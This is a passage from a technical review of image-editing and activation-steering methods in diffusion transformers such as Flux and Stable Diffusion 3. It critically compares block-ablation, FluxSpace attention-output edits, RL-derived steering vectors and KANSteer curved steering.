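The selection of the two middle blocks also depends on the similarity measure. Avrahami and colleagues repeated the ranking with three other measures. The eight outer blocks are the same under all four, but with CLIP and LPIPS, early blocks take the place of blocks 25 and 28 (3 and 4 for CLIP, 4 and 6 for LPIPS). Block 28 is the centre of Flux, with 28 blocks on either side, so this is fairly strong evidence that Flux has no indispensable block in the middle.

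In the 24-block medium version of Stable Diffusion 3, the most important blocks were 0, 7, 8 and 9. Removing block 0 again left noise, and removing any of the other three badly distorted the picture. These three are adjacent and somewhat before the centre, so this model comes closer than Flux to having an important middle region.

Damaging only one function of a block can give a very different ranking. In *FreeFlux*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) altered the position information in one Flux block at a time. Flux encodes each image token's position by rotating its query and key, the vectors that determine which tokens attend to which. They removed or shifted this rotation for the keys only and measured how much the pictures changed, using 50 prompts with five seeds each.

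Block 2 depended on position the most. Removing the position information from its keys made picture quality collapse, and shifting that information by 20 positions produced stripes. Block 0 depended on position the least. Altering its position information hardly changed the pictures, even though removing the whole block leaves nothing but noise. Dependence on position showed no simple relation to depth. A block's importance therefore depends on how it is altered, and neither experiment tests whether the block contains a direction for smiles or age.

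### Copying from a source image at different depths

Avrahami and colleagues tested the blocks by editing pictures with them. They generate the source picture and the edited picture in parallel, using the new prompt for the edited one. In selected blocks, they replace the keys and values of the edited picture's image tokens with those of the source. An attention layer adds up the value vectors to form its output, so in these blocks the edited picture takes its image content from the source.

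The table compares choices of blocks on 3,200 edits. Its three columns are CLIP scores that measure how well the edited picture matches the new prompt, how similar it is to the source picture, and how well the change in the picture matches the change in the text.

| Blocks that copy from the source | Match to prompt | Similarity to source | Match of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most important blocks | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
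| The same number of other blocks | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| All blocks | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

Copying in the important blocks preserves much more of the source than copying in the same number of others, and the prompt keeps almost as much influence. This confirms that the ranking reflects more than fragility. A few blocks, far apart in the network, control much of a picture's appearance. Leaving out a fifth of these blocks made no visible difference, but leaving out more let the subject's identity or the background change.

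Li and Ye (2026), in *AttnRouter*, came to a conclusion that favours the middle. They studied Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, a 60-block transformer that edits a given picture according to a written instruction. It processes 4,096 tokens for the picture being generated together with 4,096 tokens for the source picture. In a chosen range of blocks, Li and Ye blend the keys of the two pictures:

K_new = α · K_source + (1 − α) · K_generated

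They do the same with the values. The next table gives the results for 100 instructions with α = 0.3. The instruction score comes from CLIP and the similarity score from DINOv2.

| Blocks with blending | Match to instruction | Similarity to source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.219 | 0.557 |
| 0–15 | 0.223 | 0.754 |
| 15–30 | 0.219 | 0.565 |
| 30–45 | 0.220 | 0.585 |
| 45–60 | 0.204 | 0.811 |

Li and Ye inspected the images and found that blending in the first or last quarter of the network produced near-copies of the source without the requested edit. They conclude that blocks 30 to 45 are the part of the network that controls editing.

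Blocks 30 to 45 more likely gave the best edits because blending had a mild enough effect there to leave room for the instruction. The same amount of blending raised similarity to the source by 0.20 to 0.25 in the outer quarters but by only 0.01 to 0.03 in the two inner ones, so the outer blocks influence the picture more. Weaker blending might also work in the outer quarters, but Li and Ye varied α only in the inner ones.

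Their instruction score is also unreliable. It was highest for blocks 0 to 15, where the model supposedly failed to follow the instructions, and rose by just 0.001 for blocks 30 to 45. Even if we take the results at face value, the best range is the third quarter of the network, not its centre.

Timing had a clearer effect than depth. Blending during the first 7 of the 28 steps gave nearly all the benefit of blending throughout, while blending during any later group of 7 steps gave almost none. This agrees with the results from Asyrp and U-ViT.

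The best blocks also depend on the kind of edit. To add an object, Wei and colleagues copy from the source in the blocks that depend most on position, because the rest of the picture has to stay where it is. To make a standing dog jump, they use the blocks that depend least on position, so the dog keeps its fur but can change its pose. To replace a background, they copy the foreground values in every block.

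All these methods copy features from a particular source image. They show where a transformer processes image content, but they can't show homogeneity because they have no fixed direction to apply to different images.

### Where attributes enter and where they can be read

A different approach is to follow one concept through the network. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, measured how much the words for a concept contribute to the image tokens in each block. An attention layer consists of several heads, which each compute their own attention weights. The contribution of text token j to image token i is

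cont_{i,j} = ‖ Σ_h a^h_{i,j} · v^h_j · W^h_o ‖

where a is the attention weight in head h, v is the value vector of the text token, and W_o is the head's output matrix. Zarei and colleagues averaged this over image tokens, prompts and seeds, and picked the blocks with the highest scores. They then checked the choice by giving only those blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert" in place of "the Batman walking through a desert".

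In SANA, a small set of blocks contributed most of the information, while in PixArt-α it was more spread out, although some blocks came up repeatedly. Neutralising four of PixArt-α's 28 blocks removed the recognisable style of about 80 percent of the artists tested. Removing Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's about twelve. In Flux, copyrighted characters, landmarks and celebrities were much easier to remove than animals, so information about animals is probably spread over more blocks.

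These experiments show where words affect the image, which may not be where the resulting attribute is easiest to edit. Once a block writes something into the residual stream, all later blocks can use it, so an attribute that enters in block 10 might still be editable in block 20.

Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, studied attributes that the prompt leaves open. They generated pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a person" and used a classifier to label the person in each one as a man or a woman. At each attention layer, they trained a linear probe to predict that label from the activations, averaged over the picture. They then took a steering vector from the probe's weights, scaled it to length 1, and added it to the activations with a chosen strength.

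Their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a U-Net, show that the method finds the middle of a network when the middle is a good place to edit. The probes were most accurate around the bottleneck, and the layers that Zaleska and colleagues selected for gender, age and race always included the bottleneck.

Their results for transformers are less specific about depth. In SANA they chose the 6 best of the 20 self-attention layers, and in the example pictures, steering only those disturbs the background less than steering all 20. In Flux they steered ten blocks but didn't list them. Steering toward women raised the share of women from 61 to 98 percent, and steering toward men raised the share of men from 39 to 95 percent. The pictures stayed fairly similar to the originals, with CLIP similarities of 0.869 and 0.831.

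This is good evidence that a few Flux blocks are enough to change an attribute with fixed vectors. It doesn't show that those blocks work better than others, because Zaleska and colleagues give no figures for ten randomly chosen blocks. They made that comparison in SDXL, a U-Net, by steering pictures of "the USA president" toward Barack Obama. This worked in 83 percent of cases with the 20 best of 70 layers, 51 percent with 20 random layers and 91 percent with all 70. If random blocks in Flux worked as often as random layers did in SDXL, selecting blocks would improve the results, but many blocks would be usable.

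### Single attention heads

Whole blocks may be too coarse a unit, because heads in the same block can do different things. Ahn, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Perturbation Guidance via Attention Head Selection*, tested single heads in Stable Diffusion 3. They disable a head by making each token attend only to itself. They then push the prediction away from the one that the damaged network makes:

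guided = (1 + w) · original − w · perturbed

If disabling a head makes the picture brighter, for example, this formula makes it darker, so it amplifies whatever the head contributes.

Different heads amplified different properties, including darkness, blue tones and lighting. One head in layer 11 consistently skewed the shapes in the picture. Combining it with a lighting head from layer 1 produced both effects, much as directions in h-space can be combined. Heads in the same layer often had different effects, and some individual heads improved the picture even in layers that gave poor results as a whole.

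Ahn and colleagues then searched for the heads that most improved a chosen score, either general image quality or quality in a given style. No layer supplied as much as 12 percent of the selected heads, and they conclude that useful heads aren't confined to particular layers. But an equal split across the 24 layers would give each about 4 percent, so a layer that supplied close to 12 percent would have nearly three times its equal share.

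The selected heads were also spread very unevenly across layers. The last eight layers, a third of the network, contained only 2.9 percent of the heads selected for general quality but 24.8 percent of those selected for style. Overall quality therefore depends mostly on heads in the first two thirds of the network, while style also involves the late layers.

The effects also carried over to new prompts. Ahn and colleagues selected heads for particular styles and tested them on 50 descriptions that they hadn't used in the search. The PickScore, a model's estimate of human preference, rose from 19.66 without guidance to 20.70 with it. Some heads produced their style even when the prompt was empty, while others needed the prompt to name the style. This comes closer to homogeneity than the copying experiments do, because the same heads work for many pictures. But the change they make is different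 for each picture, so it isn't a steering vector.

### Is importance concentrated at mid-depth?

Two different methods suggest that Stable Diffusion 3 determines the structure of a picture well before the last third of its layers, but neither singles out the middle. The blocks whose removal does the most damage are all among the first ten, and the heads that improve general quality are nearly all in the first sixteen layers.

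Flux has important blocks at its start, at its end and where the block type changes. The evidence for important blocks at its centre depends on the similarity measure. The model that Li and Ye studied responded most strongly in its first and last quarters. These results suggest that transformers don't all rely on a single central layer the way the face U-Net seems to rely on its bottleneck. They also show that which parts matter most depends on the model, the kind of edit and the method.

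The methods agree less than they might because most measure what a block adds to the residual stream, while h-space editing changes everything that passes through a layer. The same difference weakened Surkov and colleagues' evidence against the bottleneck of SDXL Turbo. A block can add little and still be a good place to edit, because the stream at that depth contains the output of all the earlier blocks. Removing block 30 of Flux has a small effect, but adding the right vector to the stream after block 30 might have a large one. Finding the best depth for editing would require adding the same kind of direction after each block in turn and comparing its effect with that of random vectors of the same length.

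## Are attention outputs in Flux an equivalent editing space?

In *FluxSpace*, Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag edit images by changing the attention outputs for the image tokens in Flux's 19 joint blocks. They call the space of these outputs FluxSpace. The method needs only a short prompt for the edit, such as "eyeglasses", with no training or example images, and it changes faces while keeping people recognisable. But it computes a new vector for every image, layer and denoising step, so its success is little evidence that Flux has shared directions like those in h-space.

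### How the edit works

At each edited step, the method computes three versions of every joint attention layer's output. All three use the same image tokens and differ only in the text:

- the base output, b, uses the prompt for the original picture, such as "portrait photo of a man"
- the edit output, e, uses the prompt for the change, such as "eyeglasses"
- the empty output, n, uses an empty prompt

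Dalva and colleagues treat n as what the layer knows about the image without any text. They remove the part of e that points along n, and add the remainder, r, to the base output with strength λ:

r = e − (e · n / ‖n‖²) · n

b_edited = b + λ · r

For example, suppose each output has only two numbers, with n = (4, 3), e = (4, 3.5) and b = (5, 3). Then e · n is 26.5 and ‖n‖² is 25, so the part of e along n is 1.06 · (4, 3) = (4.24, 3.18). Subtracting it from e leaves r = (−0.24, 0.32), which is perpendicular to n. With λ = 5, the strength that Dalva and colleagues use for eyeglasses, the output changes from (5, 3) to (3.8, 4.6).

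In this example r has a length of only 0.4, while e has a length of 5.3, because the edit prompt and the empty prompt give similar outputs. If the real outputs are also this similar, that would explain why strengths of 5 or 8 don't ruin the picture.

The procedure resembles classifier-free guidance, which also runs the network with and without a prompt and amplifies the difference. Guidance would use e − n, which is (0, 0.5) in the example. The two formulas differ most when a prompt only lengthens the output vector. If e were 1.5 · n, subtraction would give 0.5 · n, while the projection would give zero.

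The remainder r contains everything the word "eyeglasses" contributes at that layer, apart from the part along n, so it isn't the difference between a face with glasses and the same face without them. If the user gave the original prompt as the edit prompt, r would usually not be zero, and the method would just strengthen the original prompt. By contrast, the labelled directions that Haas and colleagues found in h-space come from comparing images with and without an attribute.

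*FluxSpace* doesn't specify, in the main text or the supplement, whether the dot product is taken over each token separately or over all the tokens together. The choice affects how local the edit is. Suppose a background token and a face token both have the empty output (1, 0), and the edit prompt leaves the background token's output unchanged but changes the face token's to (3, 1). Projecting each token separately gives r = (0, 0) for the background and (0, 1) for the face. Projecting both together gives (−1, 0) for the background and (1, 1) for the face, so the edit would alter the background token even though the edit prompt hadn't changed its output.

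An optional mask, computed from the attention weights between the image tokens and the first token of the edit prompt, limits the edit to part of the picture. Dalva and colleagues rescale these weights to run from 0 to 1, apply the sigmoid σ(10 · (m − 0.5)) to each rescaled weight m, and edit only the tokens where the result is at least 0.5. The sigmoid doesn't change which tokens are selected, because its value is at least 0.5 exactly when m is. But the rescaling always gives some token the value 1, so the mask always selects a region to edit, even if nothing in the picture relates to the prompt.

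The complete method also shifts the pooled prompt vector in the modulation toward the edit prompt, which mainly changes a picture's overall look.

### Why the joint attention layers?

Dalva and colleagues chose these layers because they regard Flux's joint blocks, which have separate weights for text and image tokens, as the place where the text influences the content of the image. But image tokens also attend to text tokens in the 38 single-stream blocks, which the method doesn't edit. Five of the ten blocks that Avrahami and colleagues found most important in Flux are single-stream.

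Dalva and colleagues also write that attention outputs gradually add content to the image "without any residual connections between different blocks", unlike in a U-Net. This is wrong as stated, because every block in Flux has residual connections. These connections form the residual stream and allow the attention layers to add content gradually. Flux does lack the U-Net's long skip connections, which is probably what Dalva and colleagues meant.

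Even with this correction, the architecture doesn't support the further claim that each attention layer controls image content independently of the other blocks, because each layer's output depends on the earlier blocks and affects the later ones. An edit to one attention output also leaves the rest of the stream unchanged, much as an edit at the U-Net bottleneck leaves the skip connections unchanged.

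FluxSpace is also far larger than h-space, so narrowness doesn't explain why its edits work. Each attention output is as large as the image stream, so for a 1024×1024 picture the 19 joint layers produce about 239 million numbers per step, roughly 7,300 times as many as the bottleneck of the face U-Net.

### An equivalent edit to the residual stream

Editing an attention output has exactly the same effect as editing the residual stream just after it. A joint block multiplies the attention output by a gate g and adds it to the stream X, so with the edit the stream becomes

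X + g · (b + λ · r) = (X + g · b) + λ · g · r

The left side is the FluxSpace edit. The right side leaves the attention output unchanged and adds the vector λ · g · r to the stream. FluxSpace is therefore not a separate location for Flux's editable content. The method is distinctive in how it finds the vector.

Attention outputs are convenient for finding it because all three versions start from the same image tokens, so the difference between them shows what the text contributes at that one layer. Comparing the whole stream under three prompts would also include differences from every earlier block.

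The equivalence is slightly weaker for a steering vector. The gate depends on the timestep and the pooled prompt, so a vector that is constant at the attention output would vary somewhat in the residual stream.

### How well the edits preserve the picture

Dalva and colleagues measured two edits on 60 pictures generated by FLUX.1-dev in 30 steps. The eyeglasses edit always had a strength of 5 and started at step 3, and the smile edit always had a strength of 8 and started at step 5.

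They compared the results with four other methods. LEDITS++ and TurboEdit use U-Nets from the SDXL family. Sliders-FLUX trains a small addition to Flux's weights for each attribute, and RF-Inversion edits with Flux using a new caption. In the table, both kinds of score come from CLIP, and "similarity" means similarity to the unedited picture. The last column shows the average rating from 50 people on a scale from 1 to 5.

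| Method | Eyeglasses: match to text | Eyeglasses: similarity | Smile: match to text | Smile: similarity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEDITS++ | 0.372 | 0.864 | 0.363 | 0.866 | 3.04 |
| TurboEdit | 0.363 | 0.832 | 0.369 | 0.848 | 2.75 |
| Sliders-FLUX | 0.288 | 0.836 | 0.362 | 0.827 | 3.34 |
| RF-Inversion | 0.305 | 0.935 | 0.344 | 0.883 | 2.91 |
| FluxSpace | 0.318 | 0.942 | 0.350 | 0.904 | 4.19 |

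FluxSpace preserved the pictures best by two similarity measures, one of them from DINOv2. Its edits ranked only third of the five methods at matching the text for eyeglasses, and fourth for the smile. Similarity and text match have to be read together, because a method that changed nothing would get perfect similarity.

The fairest comparison is with the two methods that also use Flux. FluxSpace did better than RF-Inversion on both scores for both edits. But Dalva and colleagues had to test RF-Inversion's smile edits with its settings for age edits, because its developers hadn't published any for smiles. Sliders-FLUX beat FluxSpace only on how well the smile matched the text.

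The human ratings show a clearer advantage. But raters gave a single score for how well the edit showed the attribute and kept the person's features, so the ratings don't separate the two.

Dalva and colleagues also report no scores for editing the attention outputs alone. For the measured edits, they used the mask and shifted the pooled prompt vector as well as the attention outputs, with a pooled-vector strength of 0.8 for eyeglasses and 0.5 for the smile.

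FluxSpace also tested smile edits on SFHQ, a collection of synthetic faces that Flux hadn't generated. It used RF-Inversion to recover a starting point for each face, then compared FluxSpace edits with RF-Inversion's own. The FluxSpace edits had higher DINOv2 similarity to the input (0.724 against 0.710) but matched the text slightly less well (0.322 against 0.333).

On a face-recognition measure where lower is better, the FluxSpace edits scored 0.063 against the reconstructed face but 0.475 against the input, so most of the identity loss came from reconstructing the face rather than editing it. RF-Inversion scored 0.077 against the reconstruction and 0.456 against the input, so FluxSpace was slightly worse at preserving the input's identity.

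### Is there a shared direction?

None of these experiments tests homogeneity, because only the edit prompt and its strength stay the same across images. The network recomputes the vector for each image, and the result depends on the face, the pose and everything else in the image tokens.

Asyrp's ordinary edits have the same limitation, which Kwon and colleagues addressed by averaging the arrays from 20 images. Dalva and colleagues don't report a similar test in Flux, but it would be easy to run one by averaging r over many pictures, separately for each layer and step, and adding the result to new pictures. Since faces can be anywhere in a Flux picture, it would make sense to average over the tokens in the masked region as well.

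Zaleska and colleagues changed the gender of people in Flux pictures with fixed vectors at the attention layers of ten blocks, which is some evidence that an average of r could work. But they found their vectors by training classifiers, so their result doesn't show that an average would work.

The evidence on the other tests is also thin. In the published examples, smile and gender edits become stronger as λ increases, but Dalva and colleagues report no tests of negative strengths or of adding two edits together, and no comparison with random vectors. That comparison matters particularly here because the method multiplies r by 5 or 8 and adds it at up to 19 layers in each step. A suitable control would replace r with a random vector of the same length at each layer and keep the same mask.

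The method doesn't require directions to be stable across timesteps either, since it computes new ones at every step. Dalva and colleagues did vary the step at which editing starts, and found that earlier starts gave larger changes and preserved less of the original. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (Ekin and Gandelsman, 2026) reports that the default settings in FluxSpace's released code edit local attributes from step 3 to step 30, the end of the run, and style only from step 0 to step 3. By contrast, Asyrp and the U-ViT method add a smile early and stop about halfway. FluxSpace may be able to continue to the end because the mask protects most of the picture.

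The mask also complicates the claim that the attention outputs encode "highly disentangled" information. In one of the examples, adding sunglasses without the mask changes the person's expression too, and the mask prevents this, so some of the apparent disentanglement comes from blocking the edit in other parts of the picture. A mask can't separate attributes that occupy the same region, such as age and a smile. Dalva and colleagues didn't score side effects on other attributes, whereas Haas and colleagues did for h-space.

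Most importantly, Dalva and colleagues never tested the edit outside the joint attention layers. Their ablations vary the mask, the starting step and the strengths of the two edits, one at a time. The supplement to *FluxSpace* extends these ablations to cars, food, animals and street scenes but doesn't compare layers. The results show that the method works in the joint attention layers, but not that it works better there than in the single-stream blocks, the MLP outputs or the network's final prediction.

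### Later comparisons

Developers of rival methods have since tested FluxSpace on more kinds of edits. They agree that it preserves the original image well but find that it often changes too little.

Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) compared FluxSpace with their own method, SAEdit, which edits the text tokens before they enter Flux. Participants in their user study saw three strengths of the same edit from two methods and chose between them. They preferred SAEdit to FluxSpace 59 percent of the time for preserving the picture, 92 percent for making a clear and gradual edit, and 93 percent overall.

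The study collected 390 responses across four rival methods, or about 98 per method if evenly divided. With so few responses, 59 percent isn't clearly different from an even split, but 92 percent is. Of the four, FluxSpace came closest to SAEdit on preservation and lost by the most on edit clarity.

Ekin and Gandelsman used 198 prompts to compare FluxSpace with their own method, which adds a fixed vector to selected text tokens. For FluxSpace, they ran the code released by gemlab-vt, the GitHub account that hosts the project. A model that answers questions about images scored how well each picture showed the requested attribute, and they measured success as the increase in that score. They measured the change to the picture with DreamSim, a visual distance where lower means closer to the original. Both methods in the table use FLUX.1-dev.

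| Kind of edit | FluxSpace: success | FluxSpace: change to picture | Text vector: success | Text vector: change to picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, such as smile or age | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Whole scene, such as season or crowd size | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Style, such as cartoon or anime | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

For local edits, FluxSpace achieved about half the success with less than half the change to the picture. The chosen strength may just have been too low. Ekin and Gandelsman used a strength of 5 for every edit, while Dalva and colleagues had used 8 for smiles. For style edits, FluxSpace did worse on both measures, so a higher strength alone probably wouldn't make it match the other method.

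The edits to whole scenes almost completely failed. Ekin and Gandelsman list default settings for local and style edits but none for whole scenes. If they used the local settings, the mask would have confined a change of season or weather to part of the picture. The supplement to *FluxSpace* shows successful edits that add snow, autumn and a crowded street, so the method can make such changes with suitable settings. Needing different settings for each kind of edit is still a practical weakness.

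Ekin and Gandelsman also measured how evenly the edits progress. They generated six pictures of increasing strength and calculated, for each of the five intervals, its share of the total increase in the attribute, p_i, and its share of the total visual change, q_i. Their score is

MID = ½ · Σ |p_i − q_i|

where 0 is best. FluxSpace had the best score of all the methods, 0.33, compared with 0.39 for their own method on Flux. This is only weak support for proportional strength. If all the change happened in a single interval, p_i and q_i would still agree and the score would be 0. Because the formula uses shares, a series of pictures that hardly change can also score well.

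These results partly conflict with the original evaluation. Dalva and colleagues found that Sliders-FLUX matched the text less well than FluxSpace for eyeglasses, while Ekin and Gandelsman found that Sliders-FLUX produced stronger edits overall, with a success score of 0.36 against 0.15 for FluxSpace. Much of the difference is probably due to the choice of edits and settings. Dalva and colleagues scored two edits of faces with settings chosen for each, whereas Ekin and Gandelsman applied default settings to 15 kinds of edits.

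Prompts can also be combined without editing the attention layers. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Barycentric Guidance*, control how pleasant and how excited a facial expression looks. They run an image-editing model with three emotion prompts, such as "happy" and "excited", and take a weighted average of its predictions:

D = w₁ · D(x_t, y₁) + w₂ · D(x_t, y₂) + w₃ · D(x_t, y₃)

Here y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the prompts, and the weights add up to 1. This combines the effects of the prompts at the network's output, whereas FluxSpace combines them inside the joint attention layers.

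Mannering and colleagues also used colour prompts to recolour a flower. In their example pictures, averaging the predictions changes the colours smoothly, while averaging the prompts' text embeddings causes sudden jumps.

Smooth edits can therefore be made outside the attention layers, but these examples don't show which location preserves more of the image. A direct test would apply the FluxSpace formula to Flux's final prediction, with the same prompts and mask, and adjust the strength until both edits changed the attribute equally. If the attention-layer edit then preserved more of the image, that would be the first good evidence that the location matters.

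## Can one fixed vector added between blocks steer a diffusion transformer?

A fixed vector can steer a diffusion transformer, but the best-measured successes are improvements in picture quality and prompt following, not edits to attributes such as a smile. Adding a vector to the residual stream between two blocks is the closest equivalent to adding Δh at the U-Net bottleneck. Every later block receives the altered stream, and a plain DiT or Flux has no long skip connections to carry the unaltered stream to later blocks.

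### One vector for every token

Let h_i be the activation of token i after some block. The edit is

h_i ← h_i + α · s, for every token i

where s is the steering vector and α is its strength. Because s is the same for every token, picture and prompt, the edit works like one extra bias term in the block.

Using the same s for every token leaves far fewer numbers to estimate. For a 1024×1024 picture in Flux, an array with separate values for all 4,096 image tokens has 12.6 million numbers, while a shared vector has 3,072. Each picture also provides 4,096 examples of how a token changes, instead of one example per position. These examples aren't independent, because neighbouring tokens resemble each other, but averaging over them still removes much of the variation unrelated to the attribute. The edits that failed in the middle of U-ViT used an array with separate values for each token.

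A shared vector also works at any resolution and doesn't require the subject to be in a particular place, but it can't specify where to make a change. Asyrp's smile array can change the mouth without changing the forehead. A shared vector shifts the tokens for the mouth, the forehead and the background in the same direction, so the later blocks have to turn that uniform shift into a smile in one place. A mask can restrict the edit to some tokens, but each picture then needs its own mask.

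### Reinforcement learning as a fixed shift

The largest test of fixed vectors in diffusion transformers comes from research on reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, which is often the last stage of training, the model generates pictures, a scoring program rates them, and training adjusts the weights to raise the scores. The new weights change each token differently, depending on its content. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the improvement remains if every token gets the same change instead.

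They froze the original model and added a vector after every block. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the 24 blocks have 47 outputs, 24 for image tokens and 23 for text tokens, because nothing uses the text tokens after the last block. Each output has separate vectors for the guidance passes with and without the prompt, and for the early and late halves of the run. Each vector has 1,536 numbers, so the whole set has

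47 × 1,536 × 2 × 2 = 288,768 numbers

RL had trained 18.8 million numbers, 65 times as many, in a LoRA, a small add-on to the model's weights.

To find the vectors, Meral and colleagues made the steered model imitate the RL-tuned one. They took pictures from the RL-tuned model, added noise, and minimised the difference between the two models' predicted velocities:

L(s) = E ‖v_s(x_t, t, y) − v_RL(x_t, t, y)‖²

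Here v_s is the prediction of the frozen model with the vectors added, and y is the prompt. The score that RL had maximised doesn't appear in this objective. For comparison, another set of steering vectors was computed in the usual way, by averaging the difference between the two models' activations. The table gives the percentage of RL's improvement that each set of vectors recovered on test prompts.

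| Model | What RL improved | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | predicted human preference (PickScore) | 61.0 | 90.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | legible text | 21.5 | 94.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | requested objects and their arrangement | 12.2 | 95.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev | predicted human preference (PickScore) | 64.7 | 90.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | predicted human preference (HPSv2.1) | 79.0 | 96.3 |

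The fitted vectors also recovered 95.2 percent for a sixth image model, and 111.9 and 89.8 percent for two video models. In absolute terms, the original Stable Diffusion model rendered the requested text without errors in 21.4 percent of test images, the RL-tuned model in 62.9 percent, and the steered model in 60.2 percent.

One set of vectors worked for more than a thousand unseen prompts, a scale of homogeneity that no test of h-space approached. The vectors can also be learned without an RL-tuned model to imitate. When Meral and colleagues ran RL on the vectors alone, starting from zero, the gains were 103.6 percent of ordinary RL's for preference and 104.6 percent for legible text. In a study with 25 raters, the raters preferred the steered pictures to the original model's in 60 to 65 percent of comparisons, and to the RL-tuned model's in 50 to 52 percent.

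Random vectors of the same lengths lowered the PickScore by 4.7 points, whereas the fitted vectors raised it by 1.4. This control is easy to beat, as were the random directions that Haas and colleagues tried in h-space. A harder comparison used a LoRA, which can change each token differently, with as many parameters as the vectors. On the image models, the LoRA was not detectably better than the vectors.

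Averaging can miss a fixed vector that a layer would respond well to, so earlier failures to find one by averaging don't show that none exists. For human preference, the averaged vectors point roughly the right way but are too short. Lengthening them raised the gain from 0.95 to 1.23 points, compared with 1.42 for the fitted vectors. For legible text, the averaged vectors mostly point the wrong way, and the part of the fitted vectors perpendicular to them kept 96 percent of the gain. Haas and colleagues found their labelled directions in h-space by averaging, and Hu and colleagues looked for directions in the middle of U-ViT the same way.

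PCA would not have found these vectors either. Meral and colleagues removed each vector's components along the eight directions in which the original model's activations vary most. The remainder kept 79 percent of the preference gain and all of the gain in legible text. In h-space, by contrast, the directions of greatest variation were useful edits.

The vectors are fairly stable across timesteps. Using one vector for the whole run instead of separate early and late vectors lowered the preference gain only from 1.47 to 1.46 points. This is one of the few measurements of such stability in the diffusion editing literature, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The early vectors alone gave a gain of 1.16 points and the late ones alone 0.24, compared with 1.42 for the full set, so a single vector could suit the late steps poorly and still lose little of the gain.

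### Is the effect quality or meaning?

The vectors for legible text help the model render whatever words the prompt specifies. The same set works for a slogan on a food truck and an inscription on a ring. The vectors for arranging objects likewise aren't tied to particular objects. Both sets affect how well the model carries out a request, unlike an edit that adds a smile to every face.

The vectors for human preference resemble a style. They reduce colour variance to 54 percent of the original, and variety among pictures generated from the same prompt to 52 percent. RL has nearly the same side effects, at 55 and 52 percent. But adjusting the colour of the whole picture recovers only 8 percent of the preference gain, so the vectors do more than mute the colours.

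Meral and colleagues came closest to a semantic attribute when they tried to add a particular person. They created six fictional people and fine-tuned Flux on ten pictures of each using DreamBooth, which ties the person to a trigger word in the prompt. Then they fitted steering vectors to imitate the fine-tuned model. The vectors recovered 68 to 83 percent of the gain in facial similarity, while a LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered 81 to 91 percent. The example pictures made with the vectors show someone with the same general look but a different identity.

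A fixed vector can therefore carry some specific content, but edits that depend on the input start to do better for such content. The experiment does not show how well a fixed vector would work for a simple attribute such as age. Producing a smile is easier than producing a face absent from the model's training data, because the model can already generate smiles.

### How one vector has different effects

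A constant vector can improve many different pictures because the layers after it aren't linear. Meral and colleagues work this out for attention. Let m be the share of an image token's attention that goes to text tokens, and suppose that a steering vector shifts every text token's key by the same amount δ. The new share m′ satisfies

m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) · exp(q · δ / √d)

where q is the image token's query and d is the width of the attention head. If the exponential equals 2, a token with m = 0.20 moves to 0.33, while one with m = 0.05 moves to only 0.10. The exponential itself also differs between tokens, because it depends on q. The same shift thus makes some parts of the picture take in much more from the prompt than others, and what they take in depends on the prompt. In the real network, a normalisation layer before attention makes the shifts differ slightly between tokens, which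 adds to the variation.

Meral and colleagues confirmed this route in Stable Diffusion 3.5 by having the image tokens attend to the unsteered model's text keys and values while leaving everything else steered. The vectors then kept 20.5 percent of their gain in legible text and 10.5 percent of their gain in preference. In the same test, the RL-tuned models kept 26.4 and 24.5 percent of their gains, so the vectors and RL seem to improve pictures in much the same way.

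This weakens the result as evidence about the image tokens. When Meral and colleagues kept only the image-token vectors from the full set, the preference gain fell from 1.42 points to 0.02. But vectors fitted for the image tokens alone recovered 84.9 percent of RL's gain in preference and 91.4 percent of its gain in legible text. So fixed vectors in the image stream can produce most of the gain, although the fit relies more on the text stream when it can use both. Text tokens also attend to image tokens, so even the image-only vectors might act partly through the text.

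### Do attributes lie along straight lines?

Ordered attributes such as age or hair curliness give a stricter test of whether a vector's strength controls the amount of an attribute. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) ran this test on Flux with ten concepts, each divided into five stages, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. They generated images of all five stages from the same noise and a fixed prompt template, and recorded what block 18 added to each image token.

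They found that increasing the strength of a straight direction often has little effect at first and then a sudden one. Hair stays straight and then abruptly curls, and a young face turns elderly without passing through middle age. Their alternative, KANSteer, moves the activation along a learned curve. One small network, e, converts a token's activation x into a single number giving its position on the curve, and another, γ, converts a position into a point in activation space. The edit is

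x′ = x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

If γ is a straight line, γ(z) = c + z · w, the edit reduces to x + α · w, which is ordinary steering with the vector w. If γ is curved, the vector added depends on the token's current position. Both networks are Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which build their outputs from learned functions of one variable.

Butt and colleagues trained the curve on FLUX.1-schnell, which can generate a picture in one step. They then used the same curve, unchanged, for four-step generation and for 50-step generation with FLUX.1-dev. The table averages the results over the ten concepts. The second column is directional CLIP similarity, the third is CLIP similarity to a picture generated directly from the target prompt, and the last is the share of the real change in activations that the path fails to reproduce.

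| Model and path | Match of the changes | Similarity to prompted picture | FID | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| schnell, 1 step, line | 0.108 | 0.856 | 47.9 | 62% |
| schnell, 1 step, curve | 0.170 | 0.902 | 28.6 | 47% |
| schnell, 4 steps, line | 0.086 | 0.815 | 38.2 | 49% |
| schnell, 4 steps, curve | 0.149 | 0.863 | 28.3 | 45% |
| dev, 50 steps, line | 0.053 | 0.793 | 46.7 | 54% |
| dev, 50 steps, curve | 0.110 | 0.838 | 33.8 | 48% |

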